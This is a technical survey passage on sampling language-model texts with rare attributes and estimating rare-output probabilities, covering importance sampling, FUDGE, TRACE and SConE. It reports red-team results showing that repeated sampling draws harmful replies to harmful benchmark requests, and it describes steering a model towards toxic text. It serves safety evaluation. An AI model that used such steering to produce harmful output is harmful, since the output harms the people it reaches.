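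Soft best-of-n modifies best-of-n to bring it closer to a tilted distribution. It draws n texts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/λ), where λ plays the role of β. Its divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* guarantees a divergence below 0.1 with 14 draws at λ = 0.5, but requires about 55,000 draws at λ = 0.1. The steep tilts that pick out rare texts therefore again require many more draws.

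Best-of-n can still be a good way to get one high-scoring text. Beirami and colleagues cite several comparisons in which it improved quality more than reinforcement learning did for a given divergence. But it is unsuitable for learning what the model's texts with an attribute are typically like.

### Estimating P(A) by counting

The obvious estimate of P(A) is the fraction of n draws that have the attribute, known as plain Monte Carlo estimation. Each draw counts as 1 with probability P(A) and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is P(A) × (1 − P(A)). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the error, and dividing that by P(A) gives

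relative standard error = √[ (1 − P(A)) / (n × P(A)) ]

For a rare attribute, the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of n × P(A), where n × P(A) is the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 hits, which means a million draws at P(A) = 10^-4. At 10^-9 it requires about 10^11 draws, as Yang and colleagues calculate. A system that produced a thousand replies a second would need more than three years. Liu and colleagues suggest about a million draws for a probability of 10^-5, which gives only ten expected hits and a relative error of about 32%.

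Fewer draws usually produce no hits. The chance that n draws all miss is (1 − P(A))^n, or about e^(−n × P(A)). For an event of probability 10^-4, ten thousand draws all miss 37% of the time.

| P(A) | Draws for 10% accuracy | Chance that 10,000 draws all miss | Average events per day at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 10^4 | practically 0 | 10 million |
| 10^-4 | 10^6 | 37% | 100,000 |
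| 10^-6 | 10^8 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 10^-9 | 10^11 | 99.999% | 1 |

If n draws produce no hits, P(A) is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, because if P(A) were 3/n, all n draws would miss with probability of about e^(−3), or 5%. Ten thousand harmless replies therefore give an upper limit of only 0.0003, which would still allow 300,000 harmful replies a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering the limit to 10^-9 takes three billion draws without a hit.

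### Absolute and relative error

Estimating the probability of an event as zero when it is really 10^-9 gives an absolute error of only one billionth, but at a billion queries a day the event happens once a day on average. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that when an event's probability is far below 1/n, plain sampling with n samples can't distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20. At a billion queries a day, an event with probability 10^-10 happens every ten days on average, and one with probability 10^-20 every 270 million years.

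Estimates of such probabilities are best judged by their ratio to the true value. Penalties based on that ratio differ in which errors they treat as worst. Yang and colleagues point out that the squared relative error cannot exceed 1 for an estimate that is too low, so a method that always returned zero would score better than one whose estimates were often ten times too high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. It is u − ln u − 1, where u is the true probability divided by the estimate.

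| Estimate | Squared relative error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | infinite |
| Ten times too low | 0.81 | 6.7 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times too high | 81 | 1.4 |

The infinite penalty is a problem because methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton, who studied rare outputs over random inputs, avoided it by fitting a correction to each method's estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the correction requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user adjust how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. In their tests, the best method depended on this weighting, and a method that tended to overestimate could score best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Someone auditing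 for catastrophic failures may prefer such a method, but someone with few staff to investigate false alarms may not.

### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. One asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The researchers compared a single greedy reply, made by always choosing the most probable next token, with 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

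| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of draws can also change which model looks safer. With few replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order had reversed by 1,000 replies.

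The right-hand column counts requests that produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws, so it isn't a rate of harmful replies. A request with one harmful reply counts the same as a request with thousands, and the count can't fall as the number of draws grows. It is also very sensitive to errors by the verifier. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would count 63% of safe requests as failures. The greedy column doesn't measure the same thing with fewer samples, because a greedy reply is a single fixed text and is little evidence of how probable the other replies are.

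For 82% of the requests, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful reply in 10,000 samples. This puts the probability of a harmful reply to any one of these requests below about 0.0003, but doesn't show how far below. When harmful replies did appear, the estimates are often rough. Ten in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that even 10,000 samples give unreliable estimates for the rarest harms.

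### Rollouts from a partial text

A program could also try to apply the next-token formula by sampling some rollouts after each candidate token and estimating the continuation probability h as the fraction that end up with the attribute. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (2024) describes a common variant, which extends each of the most probable next tokens by a fixed number of tokens, scores the results and chooses the next token with the best score. Besides the computation it requires, this variant searches for a high-scoring text instead of sampling from the conditioned distribution.

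Counting rollouts is also plain Monte Carlo estimation, so it fails in the same way. If h is 0.001 after some token, 100 rollouts all fail 90% of the time. The estimate of h is then zero, and the next-token formula gives the token zero probability, although it could have led to a valid text. In the other 10% of cases, the estimate is at least 0.01, which is at least ten times too high. When the attribute is rare, h is usually small after every possible first token, so most candidates get an estimate of zero and the choice depends on which ones happened to have a successful rollout. If every estimate is zero, the formula divides zero by zero.

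More rollouts would fix this, but far too many are needed. Estimating h = 0.001 to within 10% takes about 100,000 rollouts, so with 20 candidates, the first token alone takes two million. If P(A) is also about 0.001, rejection sampling produces a complete and exact sample after about 1,000 draws on average.

The same problem affects process reward models, networks that score the individual steps of a solution, for instance in mathematics. Developers often train them on labels that come from rollouts. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) objects that the usual training treats the fraction of successful rollouts as the true probability of success, when another set of rollouts might give a different fraction. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human ones on 3,400 solutions. They used eight rollouts per step and counted a step as correct if at least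 one reached the right answer. The labels that placed the first error too early were mostly on questions the model rarely solved. If a correct step leads to the right answer in 5% of rollouts, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the step is labeled wrong.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends nearly all its draws on texts without the attribute. Importance sampling instead draws from a proposal q, a second distribution under which the attribute is more common, and corrects for the change. It rests on an identity that follows from multiplying and dividing by q(y):

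P(A) = sum over y in A of p(y) = sum over y in A of q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)]

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, in which a text in A counts as its importance weight p(y)/q(y) and any other text counts as zero. The estimate of P(A) is the average of these values over n draws. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if q gives a positive probability to every text in A that the base model can produce. If q can never produce some of these texts, the estimate is too low on average by their total probability under the base model. Angell and colleagues state the stricter condition that q must cover everything the base model can write, but covering A is enough for estimating P(A).

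Suppose A contains only two texts, s and t, with base-model probabilities 0.00006 and 0.00004, so P(A) is 10^-4. Both proposals below produce a text in A half the time.

| Proposal | q(s) | q(t) | Weight of s | Weight of t | Relative standard error, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 10% |
| Lopsided | 0.4996 | 0.0004 | 0.00012 | 0.1 | 200% |

With the balanced proposal, 100 draws are as accurate as a million draws from the base model. The lopsided proposal is also unbiased, so its estimates are correct on average, but hardly any single estimate is accurate. In 96% of runs, the 100 draws never include t, and the estimate is about 0.00006. In the remaining runs, t usually appears once and raises the estimate to about 0.001, ten times the true value.

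Yang and colleagues separate these two effects. Let r be the probability that a draw from q is in A, and let D measure how far q's relative probabilities within A differ from the base model's (D is the chi-square divergence, which is zero if they are the same). Then

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

Both proposals have r = 0.5, but D is 0 for the balanced one and about 199 for the lopsided one. If the proposal is the base model itself, then r = P(A) and D = 0, and the formula reduces to the one for plain Monte Carlo.

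Importance weights can also correct a sample. To estimate the average length of texts in A, for example, one can take the weighted average of the lengths of the draws that fall in A. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) calls this the self-normalised estimator. It doesn't require P(A), or Z for a tilted distribution, because the unknown constant cancels, but it has a small bias that disappears as n grows.

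### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The effective sample size is the usual measure of this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the effective sample size of n weighted draws equals n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. Four weights of 1 give an effective sample size of 4, while weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6. In one of the textbook's examples, the task is to find the mean of a normally distributed quantity given that it lies at least five standard deviations above its average. Ten million ordinary draws have an effective sample size of only about three, because the rest fall outside the tail and have a weight of zero.

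When texts in A are rare, the effective sample size should be calculated using only the weights of texts in A. If the proposal is the base model, every weight is 1, so the effective sample size over all n draws is n, even if none of them has the attribute.

A low effective sample size is a reliable sign of trouble, but a high one can't rule it out. When 100 draws from the lopsided proposal produce s fifty times and never produce t, the effective sample size is 50. If t then turns up once, the effective sample size drops to 1.1. The measure is therefore highest in the runs that have missed 40% of P(A). Yang and colleagues warn that the true error can be arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high, because the draws may have missed some ways of producing the event.

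### The ideal proposal

The error formula also shows which proposal is best. The error is zero when every draw is in A (r = 1) and the relative probabilities within A match the base model's (D = 0). Only the conditioned distribution meets both conditions. Every weight then equals P(A), so a single draw gives the exact answer. The best proposal for estimating how often the attribute occurs is therefore also the target distribution for generating texts that have it.

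Using the conditioned distribution itself as the proposal is circular, because computing the weight requires p(y | A), which is p(y) divided by the unknown P(A). Rejection sampling draws from this distribution, but it can't compute the probabilities of its draws, and it takes an average of 1/P(A) attempts to produce each one. A usable proposal must be easy to sample from and give the probability of each text it produces. A second left-to-right language model does both, since multiplying its next-token probabilities gives q(y). It need not match the conditioned distribution exactly. If only 1% of its texts had the attribute, but those texts appeared in the right relative proportions, it could estimate a P(A) of 10^-9 to within 10% from about 10,000 draws, instead of the 10^11 needed when sampling from the original model.

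## Reweighting each token by how the text is likely to end

The next-token formula gives a left-to-right sampler for any estimate of the continuation probability h, provided that the reweighted token probabilities are rescaled at each step to sum to one. A small network or a short calculation can estimate h with much less computation than counting rollouts. The sampler can also serve as a proposal, because it gives the probability of each text it generates.

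Errors in the estimate build up over the length of a text. Let g be the estimate of h, and let S(prefix) be the sum over tokens v of p(v | prefix) × g(prefix, v), which the program divides by at each step. The sampler then produces a text y with probability

q(y) = p(y) × g(y) / g(empty prefix) × product over the prefixes of y of [ g(prefix) / S(prefix) ]

If g is exactly h, the recursion makes S(prefix) equal to g(prefix), so every factor in the last product is 1. Otherwise, each token can contribute a factor other than 1, and these errors multiply. If every factor is 1% too high, a text of 500 tokens is sampled about 145 times too often. Rohatgi and colleagues note that researchers in several branches of machine learning call this pattern the curse of horizon. Weights and resampling can correct some of the error afterwards, but they work best when g is already close to h.

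### Learning to predict the ending from a prefix

An early method, FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), trains a separate network to estimate h. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train it in three steps:

1. Collect complete texts and label each one 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if not.
2. Cut each text after every token, and give each prefix the label of the complete text.
3. Train the network to predict the label from the prefix.

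During generation, the program appends each of the 200 most probable next tokens to the prefix and runs the network on each extended prefix. It multiplies each prediction by the base model's probability for that token, then rescales the products.

Suppose 1,000 training texts begin with the same words and 30 of them have the attribute. For that shared opening, the network receives the label 1 from 30 texts and 0 from the other 970, so its average loss is lowest when it predicts 0.03. Each training text thus acts as one rollout from each of its prefixes, and the network pools rollouts from similar prefixes. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves a formal version of this. If the training texts come from the base model, then under some regularity conditions, training on these single outcomes leads to a stationary point of the loss that has the true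 values as labels. A stationary point is where training stops making progress, which need not be the best solution.

An ordinary classifier of finished texts can't replace this network. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may give partial texts arbitrary scores. The training loss depends only on scores for complete texts, so two networks can agree on every complete text, and therefore have the same loss, while disagreeing about every prefix. The paper also notes that unfinished texts are hard to compare, so asking people to label the prefixes doesn't help much.

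In one of Yang and Klein's tests, a program that predicted how the text would end had to complete a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "fear", and the rhyme had to fall on the tenth syllable of the second. After seven syllables the program could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. A score based only on the text so far would not have favored "pretty".

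The test gave models the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had them write the second. A rule-based checker counted the second line as a success if it was in iambic pentameter, rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT-2 Medium never succeeded on its own, a version retrained for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own second lines passed only 45% of the time, mostly because the checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

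However, the completions were less fluent, and their average perplexity rose from 44 to 71. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A value of 44 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 44 equally likely tokens. Some increase is expected because lines that meet all three requirements are improbable under the base model.

The training data for this test, 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium, contained almost no correct couplets. Yang and Klein therefore trained separate networks for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence, and multiplied their predictions. If three independent requirements are each met in one text in 20, only one text in 8,000 meets all three, but each network still has plenty of examples to learn from. The product is correct only if the requirements are independent given the prefix. If the usual way of finding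 a rhyme breaks the metre, for example, the product overestimates the probability of meeting all three.

### How the training texts change the prediction

The network estimates how texts like its training texts tend to end. For the couplets, the training texts came from the base model, so the network estimated the right h. In another experiment, Yang and Klein used a network to make translations from Spanish more formal. They had trained it on a separate collection of formal and informal English sentences, so it predicted how sentences in that collection end rather than how the translation model would finish its own. The average formality score still rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and from 0.41 to 0.48 with a translation model fine-tuned on similar conversations.

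The share of training texts that have the attribute also matters. Suppose that half of them have it, but only 1% of the base model's texts do, and that the two sources are otherwise alike. A network trained on the balanced collection might predict 99% after one token and 50% after another. Dividing the odds by 99 converts these predictions to the base model's rate, giving 50% and 1%. The first token's probability should therefore be multiplied by a factor 50 times as large as the second's, but the uncorrected predictions make it only twice as large. Balanced data makes a rare attribute easier to learn, but without this correction it weakens the steering.

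Mudgal and colleagues train on the recursion instead, so the training texts can come from any source, not just the base model. For an unfinished text, the target is the average of the network's own predictions for the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For a finished text, the target is the actual reward. When the reward was the length of the reply, this network's predictions were much less noisy than those of a FUDGE network.

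Neither network learned human preferences very well. Mudgal and colleagues tested both on pairs of finished replies, where guessing would be right half the time. Each matched people's preference about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for a reward model trained only on finished replies. They are unlikely to do better on prefixes.

### Average, best and correct scores

For a distribution tilted by the weight exp(λr), where r is a graded reward and λ sets the strength, h is the average of exp(λr) over a token's possible continuations. Mudgal and colleagues instead predict the average reward of the continuations and multiply the token's probability by exp(λ × average reward), which can be much smaller than h. Suppose λ is 5 and a token's continuations earn a reward of 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. Compared with a token whose continuations never earn a reward, their method favours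 this token by a factor of exp(0.5), or 1.6, while the correct factor is 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(5), or 15.7. Their method solves a different problem, in which a penalty for departing from the base model applies at every token separately.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* scores each prefix by its best possible completion. In the earlier example, the text has the attribute with probability 0.001 if the first token is X and 0.5 if it is Y. Because either token can lead to a text with the attribute, both get the top score, and X remains nine times as probable as Y, just as with a mask. Such a score is useful for finding one good text but does not give the conditioned distribution.

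### Making a chatbot easier for beginners to understand

In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) used FUDGE to control the difficulty of a chatbot's Japanese. The base model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the predictor was ModernBERT, a much smaller network. They trained the predictor on prefixes of sentences from a web collection graded by difficulty. To limit computation, they considered only the 50 most probable next tokens.

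Six university students, most of them beginners, held spoken conversations with four versions of the chatbot without knowing which was which. They understood 39.4% of the replies from the version with a simple prompt and 83.3% from the version with FUDGE. They understood 58.3% from each of the other two versions, one with a more detailed prompt and one that chose the easiest of five replies. The prompts became less effective as the conversations went on, but FUDGE didn't, perhaps because it acts on every token. With about 36 replies per version, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the simple prompt and FUDGE is large.

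These replies don't follow the conditioned distribution. Exact conditioning adds the logarithm of h to the logarithm of the base model's probability, but Jin and colleagues gave the predictor's score a weight of 0.8 and the base model's a weight of 0.2. With a weight of 0.2, a token that the base model considers 90 times as probable as another is favored by a factor of only about 2.5. The limit of 50 tokens probably helps keep the Japanese fluent, as Jin and colleagues suspect. Fluency fell sharply when they raised the predictor's weight above 0.9. Yang and Klein mention that a multiplier can strengthen their predictor's effect, but they don't use one because it departs from the formula for conditioning.

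### A simpler model with exact sums

The TRACE method of Weng and colleagues computes h with a hidden Markov model instead of a network that predicts endings. The base model still supplies the next-token probabilities. At each step, a hidden Markov model draws a new hidden state from a fixed set, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, then draws a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Weng and colleagues used 4,096 states and trained the model on 10 million texts from GPT-2 Large. The model's predictions about the rest of the text depend on the prefix only through the current state, which carries at most 12 bits of information. This is far too little to follow an argument or a plot, but it can capture a change in tone or topic.

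The sums are exact only if the verifier also has a simple form. TRACE uses a classifier that factorises, meaning that it gives every token x in the vocabulary a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in the text:

probability that the text has the attribute = w(x1) × w(x2) × … × w(xn)

Such a classifier suits attributes that one bad word can spoil, like non-toxicity. It ignores word order, so "you are kind, not stupid" and "you are stupid, not kind" get the same score.

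Let B(z, k) be the average product of the weights of the next k tokens when the current state is z. With no tokens left, B(z, 0) is 1. Let W(z) be the average weight of a token that the model writes in state z. Then

B(z, k) = sum over states z′ of p(z′ | z) × W(z′) × B(z′, k − 1)

As with the finite-state models described earlier, the program fills a table by working backwards from the end of the text. The table doesn't depend on the prefix, so the program computes it once and reuses it for every text. During generation, it updates the probability of each state after every new token. The estimate of h is then

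g(prefix) = (product of the weights so far) × sum over states z of p(z | prefix) × B(z, k)

Consider a model with two states, calm and angry, that stays in its current state with probability 0.9. It writes an insult 1% of the time when calm and 50% of the time when angry. Insults have a weight of 0.1 and all other words a weight of 1. The average weight is then 0.991 in the calm state and 0.55 in the angry state.

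| Tokens left | B if calm | B if angry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.877 | 0.388 |

For one token left and a calm state, for example, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.991 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.947. Now suppose two tokens will remain after the next one, and the base model gives two candidates equal probability. Neither is an insult, but the model would assign the calm state a probability of 90% after the first and only 30% after the second. The estimates of h are 0.828 and 0.535, so the program changes the candidates' probabilities from 50% each to 61% and 39%, making the second less likely before any insult appears.

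### Fitting the weights

Weng and colleagues fitted the weights to scores from Perspective, an online service that rates the toxicity of a text. They minimised the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and true probabilities that a text is non-toxic. For a prediction of 0.5, this loss is about 2.6 if the true probability is 0.1 and 0.35 if it is 0.9, so the classifier learns to avoid overestimating this probability for toxic texts. The usual classification loss is a poor choice here because it penalises both errors equally.

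They also sharpened the scores before fitting the weights, by multiplying the log-odds by 10 and adding 3. A text with a 20% chance of being non-toxic then gets a target of 0.00002, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.95. This makes the target much closer to a yes-or-no attribute than to the original graded score.

An optional second step sharpens g itself during generation. Stronger sharpening reduces toxicity further but makes the text less fluent. With sharpening, even an exact h would no longer satisfy the recursion, so the leftover factors would return and the sampler would no longer target a simple tilted distribution.

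A factorised classifier, which scores text as a product of weights, represents toxicity poorly. Weng and colleagues found that the best such classifier had a loss of 0.386 against the reference scores, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. For political content, both losses were small, at 0.0064 and 0.0003. TRACE uses a factorised classifier despite this error because the factorisation allows an exact sum over the hidden Markov model's continuations.

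### Results and costs of TRACE

The main test used 10,000 sentence openings for GPT-2 Large and 1,000 for Gemma-2B, all from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web. Each method generated 25 continuations of every opening. For comparison, Weng and colleagues also ran direct preference optimisation (DPO), which retrains the base model itself on pairs of better and worse texts.

| Base model | Method | Average of the highest toxicity in 25 texts | Openings with a toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
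|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | None | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | TRACE, sharpened during generation | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |
| Gemma-2B | None | 0.359 | 23% | 15.8 |
| Gemma-2B | DPO | 0.222 | 6% | 14.4 |
| Gemma-2B | TRACE | 0.189 | 2% | 17.7 |

On GPT-2 Large, TRACE removed about as much toxicity as DPO but kept the base model's variety. The entropy of the continuations, a measure of their variety, was 52.1 for the base model, 52.5 for TRACE and 39.5 for DPO. Most continuations were already harmless, so correct conditioning should hardly reduce their variety. DPO's large drop suggests that it also removed many acceptable texts.

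Perspective supplied the scores for training the classifier and also graded the results. As a separate check, Weng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate Gemma-2B's continuations from 1 to 5, where 5 means non-toxic. The average rose from 4.39 to 4.69 with TRACE and to 4.65 with DPO. TRACE hardly changed the fluency rating.

The same comparison includes figures for FUDGE and several other methods, but most of these come from earlier papers. Two methods meant to reduce toxicity have higher toxicity scores than unmodified GPT-2, which suggests that the measurements are not comparable. The evidence that TRACE beats FUDGE is therefore weak.

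The attribute in this test, nontoxicity, was also common. Three quarters of the openings produced no toxic text in 25 attempts, so rejection sampling would need little more than one draw for most of them. TRACE's advantages here are that it works before the text is finished and needs little computation.

Generating the hidden Markov model's training texts took about 18 hours on one graphics card, and training it took another two. The same model then works for any attribute. Fitting a classifier for a new attribute takes about ten seconds, or three seconds for one of the 76 personalities. Generation takes about 1.1 times as long as with the base model alone, compared with two to three times as long for methods that guide the base model with additional language models.

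More training data for the hidden Markov model helps a little. Increasing it from 1 million to 10 million texts from Gemma-2B reduced the share of openings with a toxic text from 3% to 2%. Combining attributes is easy, because the product of two factorised classifiers is another factorised classifier. When Weng and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large towards texts that were both political and non-toxic, the average political score doubled from 0.17 to 0.34, and the share of openings with a toxic text fell from 25.7% to 2.7%.

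### A local approximation around one continuation

SConE, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, works with the neural verifier itself and needs no training. It estimates h from the verifier's score for one likely continuation and from the way small changes to that continuation would affect the score. For each of the ten most probable next tokens, the program does the following:

1. It drafts a rough continuation, giving a complete lookahead text s. To save time, a masked language model, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides, revises the draft by repeatedly redrawing some of its tokens.
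2. It computes how probable each token in the vocabulary would be at each position of the continuation, given the other tokens of s. It then treats the positions as independent, which gives a distribution over texts similar to s.
3. It runs the verifier on s and computes the gradient, which shows how the score would change if the text changed slightly.
4. It combines these results into an estimate of h, multiplies this by the base model's probability for the token, and rescales over the ten candidates.

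The gradient refers to embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents tokens. Let c(s) be the verifier's score for s, e(s) the average embedding of the tokens in s, and E the expected value of this average over the texts similar to s. The estimate is

h ≈ c(s) + gradient of c at s · (E − e(s))

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the verifier from s as a straight line. The average of a linear function over many texts equals its value at their average embedding. As the positions are independent, the program can compute that average one position at a time instead of listing exponentially many texts.

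In this example of the calculation, the continuation is one word and its embedding is a single number. The attribute is praise, and the lookahead text is "The film was dull".

| Last word | Local probability | Embedding | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.5 | −1 | 0.10 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| superb | 0.2 | 2 | 0.99 |

The expected embedding is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.1, which is 0.9 higher than that of "dull". If the gradient at "dull" is 0.2, the estimate of h is 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28. This is much closer to the correct average of the three scores, 0.40, than the score for "dull" alone, because it takes account of the other possible words. The straight line is still too low because the verifier's score rises more steeply between "dull" and "fine" than it does at "dull".

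Treating tokens as independent adds another error in longer texts. If a sentence could end in either "utterly worthless" or "truly wonderful", the local distribution may also include "utterly wonderful" and "truly worthless". The estimate also depends on which lookahead text the program drafts, since a different one may have a very different score and gradient.

### Results of SConE

Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE on Llama-3.2 1B with 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Each method generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens per opening, and best-of-n selected each continuation from ten candidates. They defined toxic probability as the share of openings for which at least one of the ten continuations was toxic. They measured perplexity with a much larger model, Llama-3 70B.

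| Steering towards toxicity | All openings | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.25% | 10.0% | 64.5% | 12.18 |
| Best-of-n | 62.50% | 37.0% | 88.0% | 13.97 |
| SConE | 93.75% | 88.0% | 99.5% | 23.87 |

SConE's advantage was largest for the non-toxic openings, where best-of-n often had no toxic candidate to choose. If all openings were alike, about 24% toxic continuations would be enough to reach the 93.75% figure, so it should not be read as the share of continuations that were toxic. SConE also used more computation, drafting up to 250 lookahead texts for one continuation (ten for each of 25 tokens), while best-of-n used ten candidates. With equal computation, best-of-n would get many more draws.

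The higher perplexity has two possible causes. Toxic continuations of harmless openings are improbable, so even exact conditioning could raise the perplexity. The steering may also have pushed the model into unnatural text. The toxic probability and the perplexity aren't enough to distinguish these causes, because even a high rate of toxic texts doesn't establish that they appear in the proportions exact conditioning would give.

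The same toxicity classifier steered the model and scored the results. This is consistent if the target event is defined by the classifier's label, but a method that follows the classifier's gradient can also find texts that the classifier mislabels as toxic. Measuring how many of the texts were really toxic would require a second classifier or human readers.

Both methods were effective at steering away from toxicity. Best-of-n reduced the toxic probability from 37.25% to 2.75%, with a perplexity of 15.46, and SConE reduced it to 0.25%, with a perplexity of 14.88. As in the main test of TRACE, the desired attribute was already common, so a few candidates are enough to find a harmless text.

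The first version of the paper gives inconsistent results for best-of-n in a third test, on writing positive film reviews. The average lowest score among ten reviews is 15.24 for best-of-n in the table but 70.79 in the text, compared with 84.50 for SConE. The table is probably wrong, because it also lists an average score of 60.66 for best-of-n, hardly above the 57.10 for unsteered reviews. Such a small gain is implausible when the same verifier picks the best of ten reviews and grades the result. The first version's abstract also reports that texts satisfy the constraint with a probability above 95%, while the abstract of the NeurIPS version by Ahmed and colleagues gives no number. The latest version is the better source for the sentiment comparison.

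### When the attribute is rare

For a rare attribute, h is close to zero after almost every token. The next-token formula depends on the ratios between these small values, so estimates of h can have tiny absolute errors and still give badly wrong ratios.

| Method | Preparation | Work per token | Main problem with a rare attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Labelled texts and a network for each attribute | Up to 200 runs of a small network | Too few successes to learn from |
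| TRACE | One hidden Markov model, then a quick fit for each attribute | About 10% more time | Fixed errors can be larger than h |
| SConE | None, but the verifier must provide gradients | Ten lookahead texts and ten gradients | The verifier's score is almost flat around ordinary texts |

A FUDGE network learns from successes in its training texts, but if P(A) is one in a million, 10 million texts contain only about ten successes. The loss may also barely penalize errors in small probabilities. With squared error, predicting 0.000001 instead of a correct 0.0001 adds only about 10^-8 to the loss, but it reduces the token's weight a hundredfold. Training on balanced data and correcting the odds helps, as does splitting the attribute into more common parts. Steering adds another difficulty because it produces prefixes that the base model rarely generates, so the network has seen few of them.

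TRACE has no random error in h, since it sums over all the hidden Markov model's continuations. Unlike a small set of rollouts, it won't return zero for every candidate because the sample contained no successes. But the errors of the hidden Markov model and the classifier are the same in every run, so repeating the calculation doesn't reveal them. These errors do little harm when the aim is to avoid a rare attribute, because h is then close to 1, and an estimate of 0.997 instead of 0.999 barely changes the result.

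Steering towards the rare attribute is much harder. Multiplying weights can express that no bad word appears, but not that at least one does, so the natural way to estimate the chance of the attribute is to subtract the chance of avoiding it from one. Suppose the true chance of a toxic ending is 0.001 after one token and 0.0001 after another. If the estimated chances of avoiding a toxic ending are off by 0.002, the error is larger than either of these chances, and the estimates may favour the wrong token.

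SConE starts from a likely continuation, which will almost always lack a rare attribute, so the verifier's score is close to zero. Its gradient is also close to zero, because most classifiers pass their result through an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 0.001 and moving to the average embedding would raise the log-odds by 5. The true score would then be about 0.13, but the linear estimate from the gradient is only 0.006. SConE can still steer when the scores of the lookahead texts differ by large factors, since 0.003 counts three times as much as 0.001. But it then relies on the scores of typical continuations, which may be a poor guide to the chance of an exceptional one. The results for non-toxic openings show that this can work when at least about one text in a hundred has the attribute, but they don't extend to one in a million.

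FUDGE and SConE also ignore all but the most probable next tokens, which matters more as the attribute becomes rarer. Suppose one opening word has a probability of only 0.001 but leads to the attribute half the time, while every other word leads to it once in 100,000 texts. That word begins about 98% of the texts with the attribute, but if it isn't among the ten candidates, SConE never samples it. Importance weights can't restore the missing texts, so if the ten candidates cover 90% of the base model's probability, an estimate of P(A) from these samples would be more than 50 times too low on average. TRACE can compute h for every token in the vocabulary, so it avoids this error as long as the program doesn't cut off improbable tokens for other reasons, such as fluency.

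## Correcting an approximate sampler with weights, resampling and Markov chains

A left-to-right sampler guided by an estimate g of the continuation probability h produces texts in the wrong proportions, because small errors in g multiply over the length of a text. Importance weights on the finished texts can correct the proportions, but only after the program has spent as much computation on unpromising texts as on promising ones. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights to unfinished texts as the program writes them. Markov chain methods revise a text repeatedly, by rewriting its last tokens or changing words anywhere in it.

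### One round of sequential Monte Carlo

The program writes several texts side by side. The partial texts are called particles, and *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes three operations that the program repeats on them:

1. Extend: draw a next token for each particle from a proposal q.
2. Reweight: multiply each particle's weight by a factor for the new token.
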